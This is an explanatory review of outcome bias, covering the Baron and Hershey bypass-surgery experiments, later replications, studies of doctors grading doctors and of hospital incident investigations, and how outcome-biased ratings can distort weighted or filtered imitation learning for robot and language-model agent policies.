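# Outcome bias in human judgments of decision quality and its effect on labeled demonstrations

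## What is outcome bias, and how can it reach an imitation-learned policy?

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as better when it happened to turn out well, even when the rater knows everything the decision-maker knew. Psychologists have studied it since at least the 1980s, mostly with short written cases about doctors and gamblers. It can also affect machine learning, because some AI systems learn by copying recorded examples, and human ratings can determine which examples count most.

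*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) shows the bias by describing the same decision with two different outcomes. A 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have it die from the operation itself. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other it fails and the man dies. Students rated the physician's decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

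In both stories, the physician made the same decision for the same patient with the same information. Only the outcome differs, meaning what happened after the decision, including the part due to chance. Decision quality is how good the choice was given the information available when the physician made it. On a crude count of years, surgery looks better, with a 92% chance of about fifteen more years, or 13.8 on average, against ten years without it. A patient who dreads dying next week might still reasonably refuse, and Baron and Hershey chose the 8% risk of death after pilot work so that the decision would look difficult. Whether or not surgery was the right choice, its outcome doesn't change the quality of the decision.

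A rater (a person who scores decisions, or a model that does so in a person's place) shows outcome bias when the outcome changes their rating of a decision's quality even though it adds no relevant information about the decision.

### Two paths from an outcome to a rating

Baron and Hershey distinguish two ways that learning an outcome can change a rating. It can act through probability, when the rater hears that the man died, comes to believe that death had been likely all along, and so thinks less of the decision to operate. It can also act directly, when the rater still believes the risk was 8% but thinks less of the decision anyway.

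Hindsight bias affects the probability path. It is the belief, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Students read a passage of about 150 words, for example on the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability to each of four possible endings. Some read only the passage, while others were also told, often falsely, that one of the endings had happened. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told an ending gave it a higher average probability than those who weren't, by 10.8 percentage points on average. When another group was told an ending but asked to answer as if they didn't know it, the gap was still 9.2 points.

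FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of these experiments and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations with 890 participants, while Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) did not replicate the original result. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings over fifty years, so the failures probably have more to do with the particular 1975 design than with the effect in general.

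Hindsight bias is thus a mistake about a probability, and it can occur without any decision to judge, as in the Gurka study, whereas outcome bias is a mistake in judging a decision and can occur even when the rater has the probability exactly right. A rater can also show both, overestimating how foreseeable a death was and then marking the physician down further for the death itself. Baron and Hershey told their raters the probabilities to isolate the direct effect of the outcome on ratings. Giving raters the true odds should help with hindsight bias, but it can't remove this direct effect, because raters in the bypass case already had the odds.

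### Who knew what

An outcome can be perfectly good evidence about a decision, which is why simply showing that people rate failures lower proves nothing about bias. Baron and Hershey sort information by who holds it:

- Joint Information is what both the decision-maker and the rater know. In the bypass case it includes the man's age, his pain and the 8%.
- Judge Information is what only the rater knows, and here that is the outcome.
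- Actor Information is what only the decision-maker knew, such as a worrying test result that never made it into the story.

When there is Actor Information, the rater has to guess at it, and a death on the operating table is evidence about what it was. The physician may have seen signs that this patient's risk was far above 8% and operated anyway, so marking the decision down is sensible, though fallible. Baron and Hershey accept that a rater who knows only the outcome can reasonably start by suspecting a bad decision behind a bad result, and they give space-shuttle accidents as an example.

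A clean test therefore has to give the rater every relevant fact the physician had. The death then cannot reveal a hidden fact, and any remaining gap between the two ratings is bias. Baron and Hershey worked towards this by giving the probability of every outcome. In a later experiment, they added that the physician had no further relevant information and did not perform the operation, so a death could not reflect on the physician's surgical skill. In another, they replaced the medical decisions with monetary gambles and told raters to assume a fair roulette wheel.

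Baron and Hershey acknowledge that raters may not believe what they read. A student may suspect, for example, that the doctor must have known something. They answer that the judgment is still biased as long as the student has no good reason for the suspicion. That seems right, but part of the measured effect might then come from a stubborn, mistaken inference about what the doctor knew, and not from the direct path.

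### Learning by copying

Imitation learning carries human judgments of this kind into the training of machines. Engineers collect demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and actions, and use them to train a policy, a learned rule that maps each situation to an action, to choose what the demonstrator chose. In robotics, a demonstration often comes from a person steering a robot arm by remote control. For example, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) used 5,000 such recordings from a simulated arm, about 35 hours in total, in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*. The situation at each moment consists of camera images, the arm's position and a written instruction. The action consists of seven joint velocities and a gripper command, fifteen times a second.

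The basic form of imitation learning is behavioral cloning. In each recorded situation, the policy gives every possible action a probability, and training makes the recorded actions more probable. Training treats a skillful recording the same way as one in which the operator hesitated or took the object on a pointless detour. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, write that a policy trained by imitation can therefore at best perform as well as its demonstrations.

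Weighted imitation is one response. Better-rated demonstrations count for more in training, through a weight on each one. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, takes this form in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025):

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ −log π_θ(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

Here N is the number of demonstrations, i indexes the demonstrations, and t indexes the steps within each one. At each step, sᵢₜ is the situation and aᵢₜ is the action the demonstrator took. The policy's adjustable parameters are θ, and π_θ(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) is the probability the policy gives to the demonstrator's action in that situation. Taking −log turns this probability into a penalty that is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The weight of demonstration i is wᵢ. The sum over t covers the steps in a demonstration, and the sum over i covers the demonstrations.

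Setting every weight to 1 gives plain behavioral cloning. A demonstration with weight 2 has the same effect on training as two copies with weight 1. If the policy is flexible enough and the possible actions are few and distinct, it ends up choosing each action in a given situation in proportion to the total weight of the demonstrations that take that action there.

Filtered imitation keeps only the demonstrations above some quality threshold, which is equivalent to giving each demonstration a weight of 0 or 1. *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains this formula, with a weight of 1 for data from runs whose total reward reaches a threshold. Percentile behavior cloning sets the threshold to keep a fixed percentage of the data.

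Weights can also apply to single actions or short stretches of a recording. Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, compare each action with what the current policy would have done. They either drop the worse actions or use weights that grow exponentially with the estimated advantage. Yan and colleagues use an exponential weight capped at 2. A stretch with no measured progress gets a weight of 1, and one that loses a tenth of the progress scale gets about 0.37. Amin and colleagues note that such weighting discards much of the data or gives it very little weight, so it acts in effect as a filter.

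Another option is to condition the policy on the rating. Yan and colleagues append a quality tag from 1 to 5 to each instruction during training, then use a tag of 5 when they deploy the robot. This keeps every demonstration in the data, but a demonstration rated 5 because of a lucky outcome would still train the policy to imitate it when given that tag.

### Where the weights come from, and the chain that follows

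Some weights involve no human rater. Yan and colleagues compute theirs from the simulator's record of progress towards the goal, and *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* uses a classifier that compares each recording with a trusted reference set. Engineers can also set weights from human labels, which take three main forms. A success flag records, yes or no, whether a demonstration reached its goal. The operators in *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) mark robot runs in nearly this way, but with a rarely used middle category. A quality score places the recording on a scale, like the 1-to-10 grades that Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) collected from ten experts in *Eval-Actions* to evaluate robot policies. In selection, a rater's judgment decides which demonstrations stay in the set. *IMBench* (2026), for example, discards recordings that score below 4 out of 5.

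A success flag records the outcome, so an operator who marks a failed run as failed has made no error. The error occurs when an engineer treats the flag as a measure of how well the demonstrator chose. With a quality score, the rater may intend to grade the decision but let the result influence the score.

Luck changes the outcome, the outcome changes the rating, the rating sets the weight, and the weight changes which actions the policy prefers. Each step in this causal chain needs its own evidence. Psychological experiments provide evidence about how outcomes affect ratings. An engineer writes the rule that turns ratings into weights, and others can inspect it. The weights' effect on the policy follows from the loss in simple cases, but in other cases it has to be measured with training runs.

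The bypass case can serve as toy training data. Two physicians face the same patient. One operates and the patient dies; the other doesn't operate and the patient lives. A filter that keeps only survivors removes the first recording, so a policy that imitates the remaining one never operates. Now take a hundred recordings of each choice, with eight deaths among the operations and none among the others. The filter keeps 92 operations and 100 decisions not to operate, so the policy operates about 48% of the time instead of 50%. The larger sample removes most of the effect of luck. The small remaining shift occurs because the filter counts survival but ignores the five extra years of life expectancy from surgery.

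Experiments with language-model agents can test a similar process, in which a written lesson takes the place of the weight. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, set up 256 synthetic tasks, each with two interchangeable tools, one of which had succeeded in 80–93% of past runs and the other in 50–70%. In a scripted earlier run, the agent used the better tool and it failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model, given the full log, picked a tool for the next run. Across eleven models, the fresh sessions picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the memory held an irrelevant note instead of the lesson.

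Nakayashiki trained no policy, so the result does not show how the weight affects one. Part of the effect may also not be an error. The effect was about four times larger in tasks where the log had no note that failures were independent. In those tasks, a recent failure could have been a sign of a fault in the tool, so avoiding the tool might have been reasonable. Chance successes of the worse tool had almost no measurable effect of this kind.

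## Do people rate the same decision differently when only the outcome changes?

Yes. In all five of their 1988 experiments, Baron and Hershey found that people thought better of a decision after a good outcome than after a bad one. Other researchers have since found the same effect in studies with hundreds or thousands of participants. The size of the gap depends on the kind of decision, and possibly on whether each rater sees one outcome or both.

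The bypass ratings of 0.85 and −0.05 come from Experiment 1. The raters in all five experiments were undergraduates. In Experiments 1 to 4, every student rated every case, so each student saw the same decision turn out well in one case and badly in another. The gap in the table is the average rating after the good outcome minus the average after the bad one.

| Experiment | Students | What they judged | Scale | Gap |
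|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions | −3 to 3 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions | −30 to 30 | 4.97 (surgery, physician decides); 4.15 (surgery, patient decides); 3.50 (diagnostic tests) |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles | −30 to 30 | 9.91 (outcome received); 5.03 (outcome passed up) |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions, and the physician's competence | −30 to 30; 0 to 100 | 2.90; 3.41 |
| 5 | 111 | Bets on cards, one outcome per student | Willingness to let the same person choose again | After wins, 18 of 56 became more willing and 1 less; after losses, 5 of 55 became more willing and 20 less |

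### Medical decisions

In Experiment 1, students rated seven matched pairs of cases, which gave 140 pairs of ratings. They rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of the pairs, the failed version higher in 9.3%, and the two equally in 46.4%. The average gap was 0.70 points across all pairs, and the net gap was about 1.3 points among pairs where the ratings differed. Many students told Baron and Hershey that they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so some of the ties probably reflect a wish to be consistent.

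The gap also varied a lot between cases, and was widest in a problem about diagnosis. A patient had one of two equally likely diseases, and the physician had to choose one of two tests to tell them apart. Baron and Hershey set the numbers so that either test would lead to a cure in about 59% of patients, so neither was the better choice. When the test pointed to the first disease, students rated the physician's choice −0.07 if the treatment then worked and −1.30 if it didn't. In another pair of cases, a physician ordered a worthless test before treating a foot infection, and there was almost no gap (1.15 after a cure, 1.20 without one).

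Baron and Hershey also included versions in which the patient decides for himself, so raters have less reason to suspect that the decision-maker knew more than the story tells. The gap remained in these versions but was smaller, at 0.48 compared with 0.80 when a physician decided. Experiment 2 repeated the surgery cases on a finer scale, from −30 to 30. Ties fell to about 35% of pairs, and this time the gap for patients' decisions was nearly as large as the gap for physicians'.

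Another worry is that students might take "bad decision" to mean a decision that ended badly. In Experiment 4, Baron and Hershey therefore also asked students to predict the physician's competence, on a scale where 100 meant the most competent physician in the United States, and to imagine that patients would use the predictions to choose a doctor. They counted only the ratings of students who said afterwards that the outcome should not affect the rating. The gaps between ratings after good and bad outcomes were small, about 5% of the length of the decision scale and 3% of the competence scale, but statistically reliable. Students with a large gap on one scale tended to have a large gap on the other (a correlation of 0.85), so the outcome affected their forecast of the physician as well as their view of the decision.

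Experiment 4 also provides evidence about hindsight bias. In half of the surgery cases, the story gave two conflicting estimates of the risk of death, such as 12% and 4%, instead of a single 8%. A death is some reason to believe the higher estimate, and a rater prone to hindsight bias could rely on it heavily. Baron and Hershey found that the gap in ratings between good and bad outcomes did not differ significantly between these cases and those with a single estimate. A sample of 29 students can't rule out a modest difference, but the result fits their claim that the outcome has a direct effect on ratings.

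### Gambles and cards

In one roulette-wheel gamble in Experiment 3, a man could choose $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. Students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Across all the gambles, the average gap was about a sixth of the scale, the largest in the first four experiments.

When the man didn't gamble, Baron and Hershey also told students what would have happened if he had. Students rated his decision to take the certain $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and at 9.3 if it would have won. He received $200 in both cases, so there was no harm to arouse sympathy or anger. Rating gaps based on what would have happened were about half the size of those based on what did happen.

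Experiment 5 is the only one of the five in which no student saw both outcomes. Students in Baron's class on thinking and decision making imagined that a classmate would place two bets on behalf of both of them. Each bet was on a card from either an ordinary deck, which was half red, or a mystery deck with an unknown share of red cards. A red card would pay each of them $20 and a black card nothing. The students first said whether they would let the classmate make two further choices, at prices ranging from being paid $5 to paying $5. They then read that the classmate had bet once on each deck and had either won both bets or lost both, and they answered the same price questions again.

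In this design, the classmate who loses with the mystery deck makes a better decision than the one who wins. Suppose a rater begins by thinking every mix of cards in the mystery deck is equally likely. Drawing one red card and putting it back raises the chance of another red from a half to about two thirds, and drawing one black card lowers it to about a third. A classmate who starts with the mystery deck should therefore stay with it after a win and leave it after a loss. In the story the classmate always switches, which is the right choice only after a loss. The students nevertheless favored the winner. After two wins that began with the mystery deck, 13 of 29 became more willing to let the classmate choose and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

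Of the 111 students, 67 did not change their answers, and 88 called the classmate an average decision-maker when Baron and Hershey asked directly. The bias in this experiment comes from the minority whose answers changed, mostly in the same direction.

### One outcome or both

When each rater sees both versions of a decision, differences in how generously people rate cancel out, which is how Baron and Hershey could detect a gap in ratings with 20 students. But raters can recognize the case and repeat their answer, which shrinks the gap. They may also guess what the experimenters expect to find, or conclude that the outcome must matter because nothing else has changed, which could widen it.

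A rater who sees only one version has no earlier answer to stay consistent with. Most ratings outside the laboratory also happen this way, because raters see only the outcome that occurred. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) used this design to replicate the bypass case in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They preregistered the study, publishing their main hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, and recruited adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The 692 people in the analysis each read one of four versions, in which either the physician or the patient decided to operate and the operation either succeeded or failed.

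| Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Gap | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Both combined | 1.78 | 0.68 | 1.10 | |

The bias clearly replicated. People rated physicians and patients about equally after a success but rated physicians lower than patients after a failure. Part of that gap may reflect ethical objections. About 7% of participants gave ethical reasons for their rating, nearly all in the physician versions, and most of these participants thought the patient should have made the choice. Of the 45 people who raised ethical concerns about a physician's decision, 29 did so after the operation had failed, which suggests that a bad outcome makes people look harder for something to object to.

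Cohen's d, in the last column, is the gap divided by a standard deviation, which lets researchers compare studies that use different scales. Aiyer and colleagues put the original effects for the same two comparisons at 0.53 for the physician and 0.21 for the patient, which makes the replication look two to four times stronger. They rightly warn against interpreting the numbers that way.

With separate groups, d divides the gap by how much people's ratings differ from one another. With paired ratings, researchers can instead divide by how much the size of the gap differs from person to person, which is often a smaller number. Aiyer and colleagues used this second method to get 0.90 for the whole of Experiment 1. Dividing the same gap of 0.70 by the typical spread of ratings, about 1.5 points, gives a d of just under 0.5. The 0.90 is therefore a different quantity from the 1.10, and the two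 are not directly comparable.

The two smaller original figures do use the ordinary spread of ratings, but the physician comparison had only 20 students, and its plausible range ran from 0.06 to 0.99. Aiyer and colleagues used a single case and changed the participants and the design at the same time. Before rating the story, everyone also had to answer four questions about it correctly, including whether the operation had succeeded, which Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge may have focused people on the outcome. In raw points on the same scale, the physician gap rose from 0.90 to 1.36 and the patient gap from 0.25 to 0.86, but there is no way to tell how much of the increase comes from seeing only one outcome.

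The effect isn't always small when people see both outcomes. In *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases*, Kakinohana and Pilati (2023) had 409 Brazilian adults rate both versions and found a d of 0.73.

The largest test with one outcome per person comes from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a study aimed at building language-model simulations of individual people. In it, 2,058 American adults took a long battery of psychological tests that included a version of the surgery case. Their average rating was 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure. When the same people rated the same version again about four weeks later, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. The failed operation seems to have carried a lower stated risk of death than the successful one, 2% against 8%. If so, the decision to perform it was the better one, and the gap understates the bias.

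Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from outcome bias in this design. In seven studies, Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, found that many biases, including outcome bias, did not correlate with cognitive ability. *What intelligence tests miss*, a British Psychological Society article on that research, adds the condition that each person sees only one version. This condition makes sense because someone who sees both versions can notice that only the outcome differs, and a sharper rater may notice it sooner. Even a careful rater can't make that comparison with only one version.

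### Do raters think outcomes should count?

When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in Experiment 1 whether they should have taken the outcome into account, seven said no and one was unsure. In Experiment 4, 29 of 33 students said the outcome should not affect a rating of the decision. Outcome bias therefore looks like a mistake by the raters' own standards, since they accept the principle but fail to follow it.

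Aiyer and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their replication. They asked the same question on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and the average answer was above 4 in all four groups. Only 44 people, about 6%, answered 1 or 2. By their own account, most participants were rating the decisions as they should.

The studies differ in ways that could explain this, though nobody has tested which difference matters. Baron and Hershey's students had just rated the same decisions with both outcomes, so the question made it easy to notice an inconsistency in their own answers. Many of the students in Experiment 4 admitted that they had been biased and said they hadn't thought much about the role of the outcome until they read the questions at the end. An online participant has seen only one outcome, and has just confirmed it in a comprehension check, so they have no second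 rating to compare with the first. Some may also have understood "the outcome" to include the chances of survival, which should count.

People who say outcomes shouldn't count still show the bias. In Experiment 1, the gap was reliable among the seven students who said this. Four students insisted that they hadn't used the outcome, and their gaps were 0.29, 0.43, 0.71 and 1.43. In the replication, the 44 people who rejected using outcomes gave average ratings of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure, though the exact size of this gap is uncertain because the group is small. The replication's discussion section describes these 44 as the people who consider outcomes important, which contradicts its own results. Agreeing with the principle isn't enough to make someone follow it, which matters for any rating procedure that relies on a sentence in the instructions telling raters to ignore outcomes.

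### Why the outcome changes the rating

Baron and Hershey proposed three explanations, and Aiyer and colleagues added others.

A death in surgery could draw raters' attention to the arguments against operating, so that they give the risk more weight when they judge the decision. Baron and Hershey tested this salience explanation in Experiment 2 by having students rate the importance of individual arguments, for example that the operation might kill the man and that this would be worse than ten more years of life without it. They subtracted the total rating of arguments against the decision from the total for arguments in favor, then compared this balance after good and bad outcomes. For physicians' decisions about surgery, the balance was more favorable to the decision after a success, which fits the salience explanation. They detected no shift for patients' decisions or for diagnostic tests,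 even though the ratings of the decisions showed outcome bias in both. Baron and Hershey say they can't explain the discrepancy. In Experiment 3, the balance shifted for outcomes that happened but not reliably for outcomes the man had passed up, although the ratings of the decisions again showed the bias in both.

So salience explains at most part of the outcome bias. Even the positive results could have another explanation, because students rated the arguments after they had rated the decision. Someone who has just given a physician a low rating may rate the risk of death as highly important to justify it.

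Another possible explanation is that people apply a useful rule where it doesn't belong. Bad results often come from bad decisions, and a person who has learned this may keep relying on it even when the story already includes everything they could use the rule to infer. Some students in Experiment 4 defended using outcomes in almost exactly these terms. This explanation fits the breadth of the results, since the same habit would affect judgments about surgery, roulette and cards. But Baron and Hershey never varied how strongly people held the rule, so their results support the explanation only loosely.

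The replication offers an indirect test of whether the bias comes from a conscious belief that outcomes should count. If it does, people who hold that belief should show much more bias. The 44 participants who rejected it had a smaller rating gap than the full sample, 0.75 compared with 1.10, but the gap was not close to zero. Aiyer and colleagues also found no sign that people's views on how much outcomes should count explained the effect of the outcome on their ratings. The bias could still come from a habit that operates without the person's approval, but that is harder to test.

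People may also treat luck as a lasting personal trait. One student in Baron and Hershey's studies thought that a good outcome showed the physician "has good luck with his decisions". Someone who believes this has good reason to hire a lucky chooser again, and Experiment 5 measured willingness to do so. Yet among the students in that experiment whose willingness changed with the outcome, only one cited the outcome as a reason, writing that the classmate "still beat the odds". In Experiment 4, Baron and Hershey excluded ratings from people who argued that outcomes were relevant, which would include open believers in luck, and the difference in ratings remained. They note that their experiments did not test this explanation directly, but suspect that the remaining students were somewhat swayed in the same way without defending it.

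Aiyer and colleagues measured perceived norms, or what a rater thinks most people would do in the same situation. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who read about a success were more confident that most others would also have gone ahead (4.04 against 3.78). Perhaps a good outcome makes a decision seem more normal, which in turn makes it seem better. In a statistical analysis of this explanation, perceived norms accounted for about 15% of the outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues did not preregister that analysis and call the result a very early indication. Every participant also rated the decision before answering the question about other people, so those answers may follow from the rating.

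They also expected people to hold the decision-maker more responsible for failures, but found the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 7, responsibility averaged 6.01 after success and 5.51 after failure, and these ratings did not help explain the bias. This counts against the idea that the low ratings after a death merely express blame.

### Does success raise ratings or does failure lower them?

All of these experiments used written stories, and the $20 bets in Experiment 5 were imaginary. The participants were students or online volunteers, although 62 medical supervisors showed a similar gap when they scored trainees' diagnoses in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*. The replication's effect sizes come from a single surgery case, and results varied between cases in Experiment 1, so there is little reason to expect the same effect sizes elsewhere.

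Neither Baron and Hershey nor Aiyer and colleagues asked anyone to rate the surgery decision without knowing the outcome. The 1.10-point difference could therefore mean that success raises the rating, that failure lowers it, or both. If ratings are used as training weights, raised ratings would give lucky demonstrations too much weight, and lowered ratings would give unlucky ones too little. Studies since 2023 do not appear to have added ratings made without knowing the outcome. Toubia and colleagues, for example, compared only success with failure.

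An earlier experiment included the missing condition. In *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*, Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues (2019) asked 46 parents of young children to rate other parents' decisions to go against an authority figure's advice. Each participant rated every decision with a good outcome, with a bad outcome and with no outcome, from 1 (the worst possible decision) to 7 (the best possible).

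| Decision about | Bad outcome | No outcome | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreational sports | 2.85 | 3.61 | 5.20 |
| Applying for first grade | 3.22 | 4.37 | 5.00 |
| Car sickness | 3.00 | 4.39 | 4.83 |
| Vaccination | 1.26 | 1.37 | 1.76 |

Averaged over the four decisions, the ratings were 2.58 after a bad outcome, 3.44 at baseline and 4.19 after a good outcome, so good and bad outcomes shifted them by similar amounts. But the effects differed between decisions. For sports, both shifts were statistically reliable, and the good outcome had the larger effect. For first grade and car sickness, only the bad outcome made a reliable difference. Parents rated refusing a vaccination so low that a bad outcome could hardly lower the rating further, and a good outcome raised it only slightly.

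The sample was small, and 19 of the 65 parents who started did not return for the second session a week later. All the ratings without an outcome came from the first session, so they may differ from the others because of timing. It is also more reasonable to draw conclusions about the decision from its outcome in these stories than in the bypass case, since a bad result after parents ignore advice may be a sign that the advice was sound.

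In a master's thesis, Hamers randomly assigned business students to read about a company's risky decisions with a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome. Students rated the decisions as highly without an outcome as with a good one, so the whole gap came from the bad outcome lowering ratings. They apparently thought the decisions reasonable to begin with, so a good outcome had little effect. Whether the bias mostly raises or lowers ratings may therefore depend on what raters think of a decision before they learn the outcome, which nobody has measured for the bypass operation.

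## Are trained experts and real-world evaluators affected?

People who grade decisions as part of their job also give lower grades after bad outcomes. Doctors do this when they score trainees and review colleagues' cases, and professional basketball coaches seem to judge their own line-ups the same way. It is harder to tell how much of this is bias than in the 1988 experiments, because most of the expert raters were not told the odds and had to guess part of what the decision-maker knew.

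### Doctors grading doctors

In the Netherlands, doctors training to be general practitioners (residents) work under a senior doctor who also assesses them. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, tested 62 of these supervisors at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. They averaged almost 20 years as specialists and eight as supervisors, and the center trains its supervisors to give feedback.

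Each supervisor read six invented cases in which the symptoms fitted two diseases. In one, a patient is short of breath, and the resident assumes pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics without considering a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. In the version with a good outcome, the antibiotics work. In the other, the patient has an embolism and gets worse. The two versions differ only in the ending, so the resident makes the same mistake in both. Each supervisor read three cases that ended well and three that ended badly but never saw both versions of the same case.

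The supervisors scored the resident's performance from 1 to 10. The average was 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient didn't, although the resident's reasoning was identical. Dutch schools and universities use the same scale, with 6 as the lowest pass, so the bad outcome lowered the average from a pass to a fail.

The supervisors also wrote comments for the resident, and about 97% of their points concerned the process of reaching the diagnosis (98% after a bad outcome and 96% after a good one). They made more critical points per case after a bad outcome (2.35) than after a good one (1.80), while the amount of praise stayed the same. When they scored the resident again after writing the comments, their scores didn't change. A rater can therefore justify a low score entirely in terms of process even if the outcome led them to it. The 97% may be slightly too high, since the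 coders counted any comment that didn't mention the outcome as a comment on process.

Van Sassen and colleagues argue correctly that the gap in scores can only come from knowing the outcome, but a supervisor could still have been using the outcome as evidence. The cases gave no odds for the two diseases, and a real resident would have seen the patient. A supervisor might suspect that a patient with an embolism looked sicker than the text conveys, and that the resident missed it. Nothing in the text supports this suspicion, so most of the gap is probably bias, but the design rules out the use of the outcome as evidence less firmly than Baron and Hershey's did.

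Unlike the Rotterdam experiment, *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) included a version without an outcome. In this study, 191 Dutch physicians, mostly emergency physicians, read four cases from an earlier American study, in which the quality of care ranged from excellent to poor. Each case came with a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome, assigned at random, and the physicians then rated the care. The table shows the share who called the care adequate in the three cases where the outcome affected the ratings.

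| Case | Intended quality of care | Bad outcome | No outcome | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Good | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma | Below average | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | Poor | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the abdominal pain case, almost the whole gap comes from the bad outcome lowering the rating. In the chest pain case, most of it comes from the good outcome raising the rating. This fits the suggestion from the studies of parents and business students that whether outcomes mainly raise or lower ratings depends on what raters think of a decision beforehand, since high ratings have more room to fall and low ones more room to rise. The pattern is tentative, because only about 64 physicians saw each version of a case, and the plausible ranges for "no outcome" and "good outcome" overlap in all three cases.

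Plaum and colleagues' fourth case described a patient with a headache who received excellent care. Physicians' ratings did not differ reliably with the outcome, and most rated the care highly whichever outcome they read about. The earlier American study also found no significant difference for this case. Plaum and colleagues think this is because physicians knew the bad outcome is rare.

They asked everyone to estimate how likely a bad outcome had been, and the estimates support this. For the headache, the average estimate was between 6.6% and 8.0% in all three groups. For abdominal pain, the average was 15% among physicians who read no outcome and 32% among those who read about a bad one. For chest pain, the averages were 49% and 62%, respectively.

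The rise in these probability estimates explains some of the fall in ratings. Part of the rise is hindsight bias, and part may be a fair inference that the patient had been sicker than a short summary without stated odds could convey. The rating gaps that Plaum and colleagues found therefore probably overstate the direct effect of the outcome.

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient was harmed under anesthesia. The cases covered eight types of complication, and the anesthesiologists read the researchers' standardized summaries of them. The original injury in each case was either temporary or permanent, and the researchers wrote a second version that was identical except for a plausible injury of the opposite severity. According to van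 Sassen and colleagues, the anesthesiologists judged care inadequate more often when the injury was permanent.

The reviewers had a summary, which can't contain everything the anesthesiologist saw in the operating room. In a real case, a permanent injury may be a sign of worse care, for example if the team took longer to notice a problem. The researchers made up the severity in the twins, so it carried no such information, but a reviewer who didn't know that had some reason to use it. Caplan and colleagues' result is good evidence that severity affects expert verdicts, but weaker evidence that the reviewers were unreasonable.

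Outcomes don't always affect physicians' judgments. In a survey based on malpractice cases, around 330 community physicians said whether a patient should have been referred to a specialist. Changing the patient's outcome hardly affected their answers, but changing how the patient had first presented affected them substantially. These physicians judged what to do for a patient, while participants in the other studies judged how well a colleague had done. A question about the action may direct attention to the facts available at the time, although none of these studies compared the two kinds of question directly.

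### Blame and investigation after hospital incidents

Hospitals also ask staff to investigate incidents and recommend changes. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, presented 212 people with three fictitious incidents involving a fall, an X-ray and a wrong dose. After each one, participants read the findings of an investigation. Versions of each incident differed only in whether the patient suffered little or no harm, severe harm or death, and participants saw a different level of harm in each of the three. Only 41 participants had expertise in patient safety. Another 71 were healthcare staff, and 100 were members of the public.

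| Rating (1 to 5) | Little or no harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff responsibility for the incident | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| How avoidable the incident was | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| Importance of investigating | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |

The effect on responsibility was statistically reliable but small, about a quarter of a point between no harm and death. Participants could also choose up to five of eight recommendations, two of which were punitive. They chose a punitive recommendation 42 times after little or no harm, 45 times after severe harm and 67 times after a death. A combined score for how much the recommendations targeted the system rather than individuals did not differ reliably between outcomes.

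The death led participants to hold staff more responsible for the incident, but it didn't change the avoidability ratings at all. If participants had treated the death as evidence that staff had missed something obvious, they should also have rated the incident as more avoidable. The outcome therefore seems more likely to have affected the responsibility ratings directly than by changing participants' beliefs about the facts. However, the avoidability ratings were already about 4 out of 5, so they had limited room to rise.

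Participants in this study read an investigation's findings about the contributing factors, so they had more of the relevant information than the physicians in the other medical studies and little reason to suspect hidden facts. But responsibility for causing an incident differs from decision quality, and some people may reasonably think that responsibility grows with the harm.

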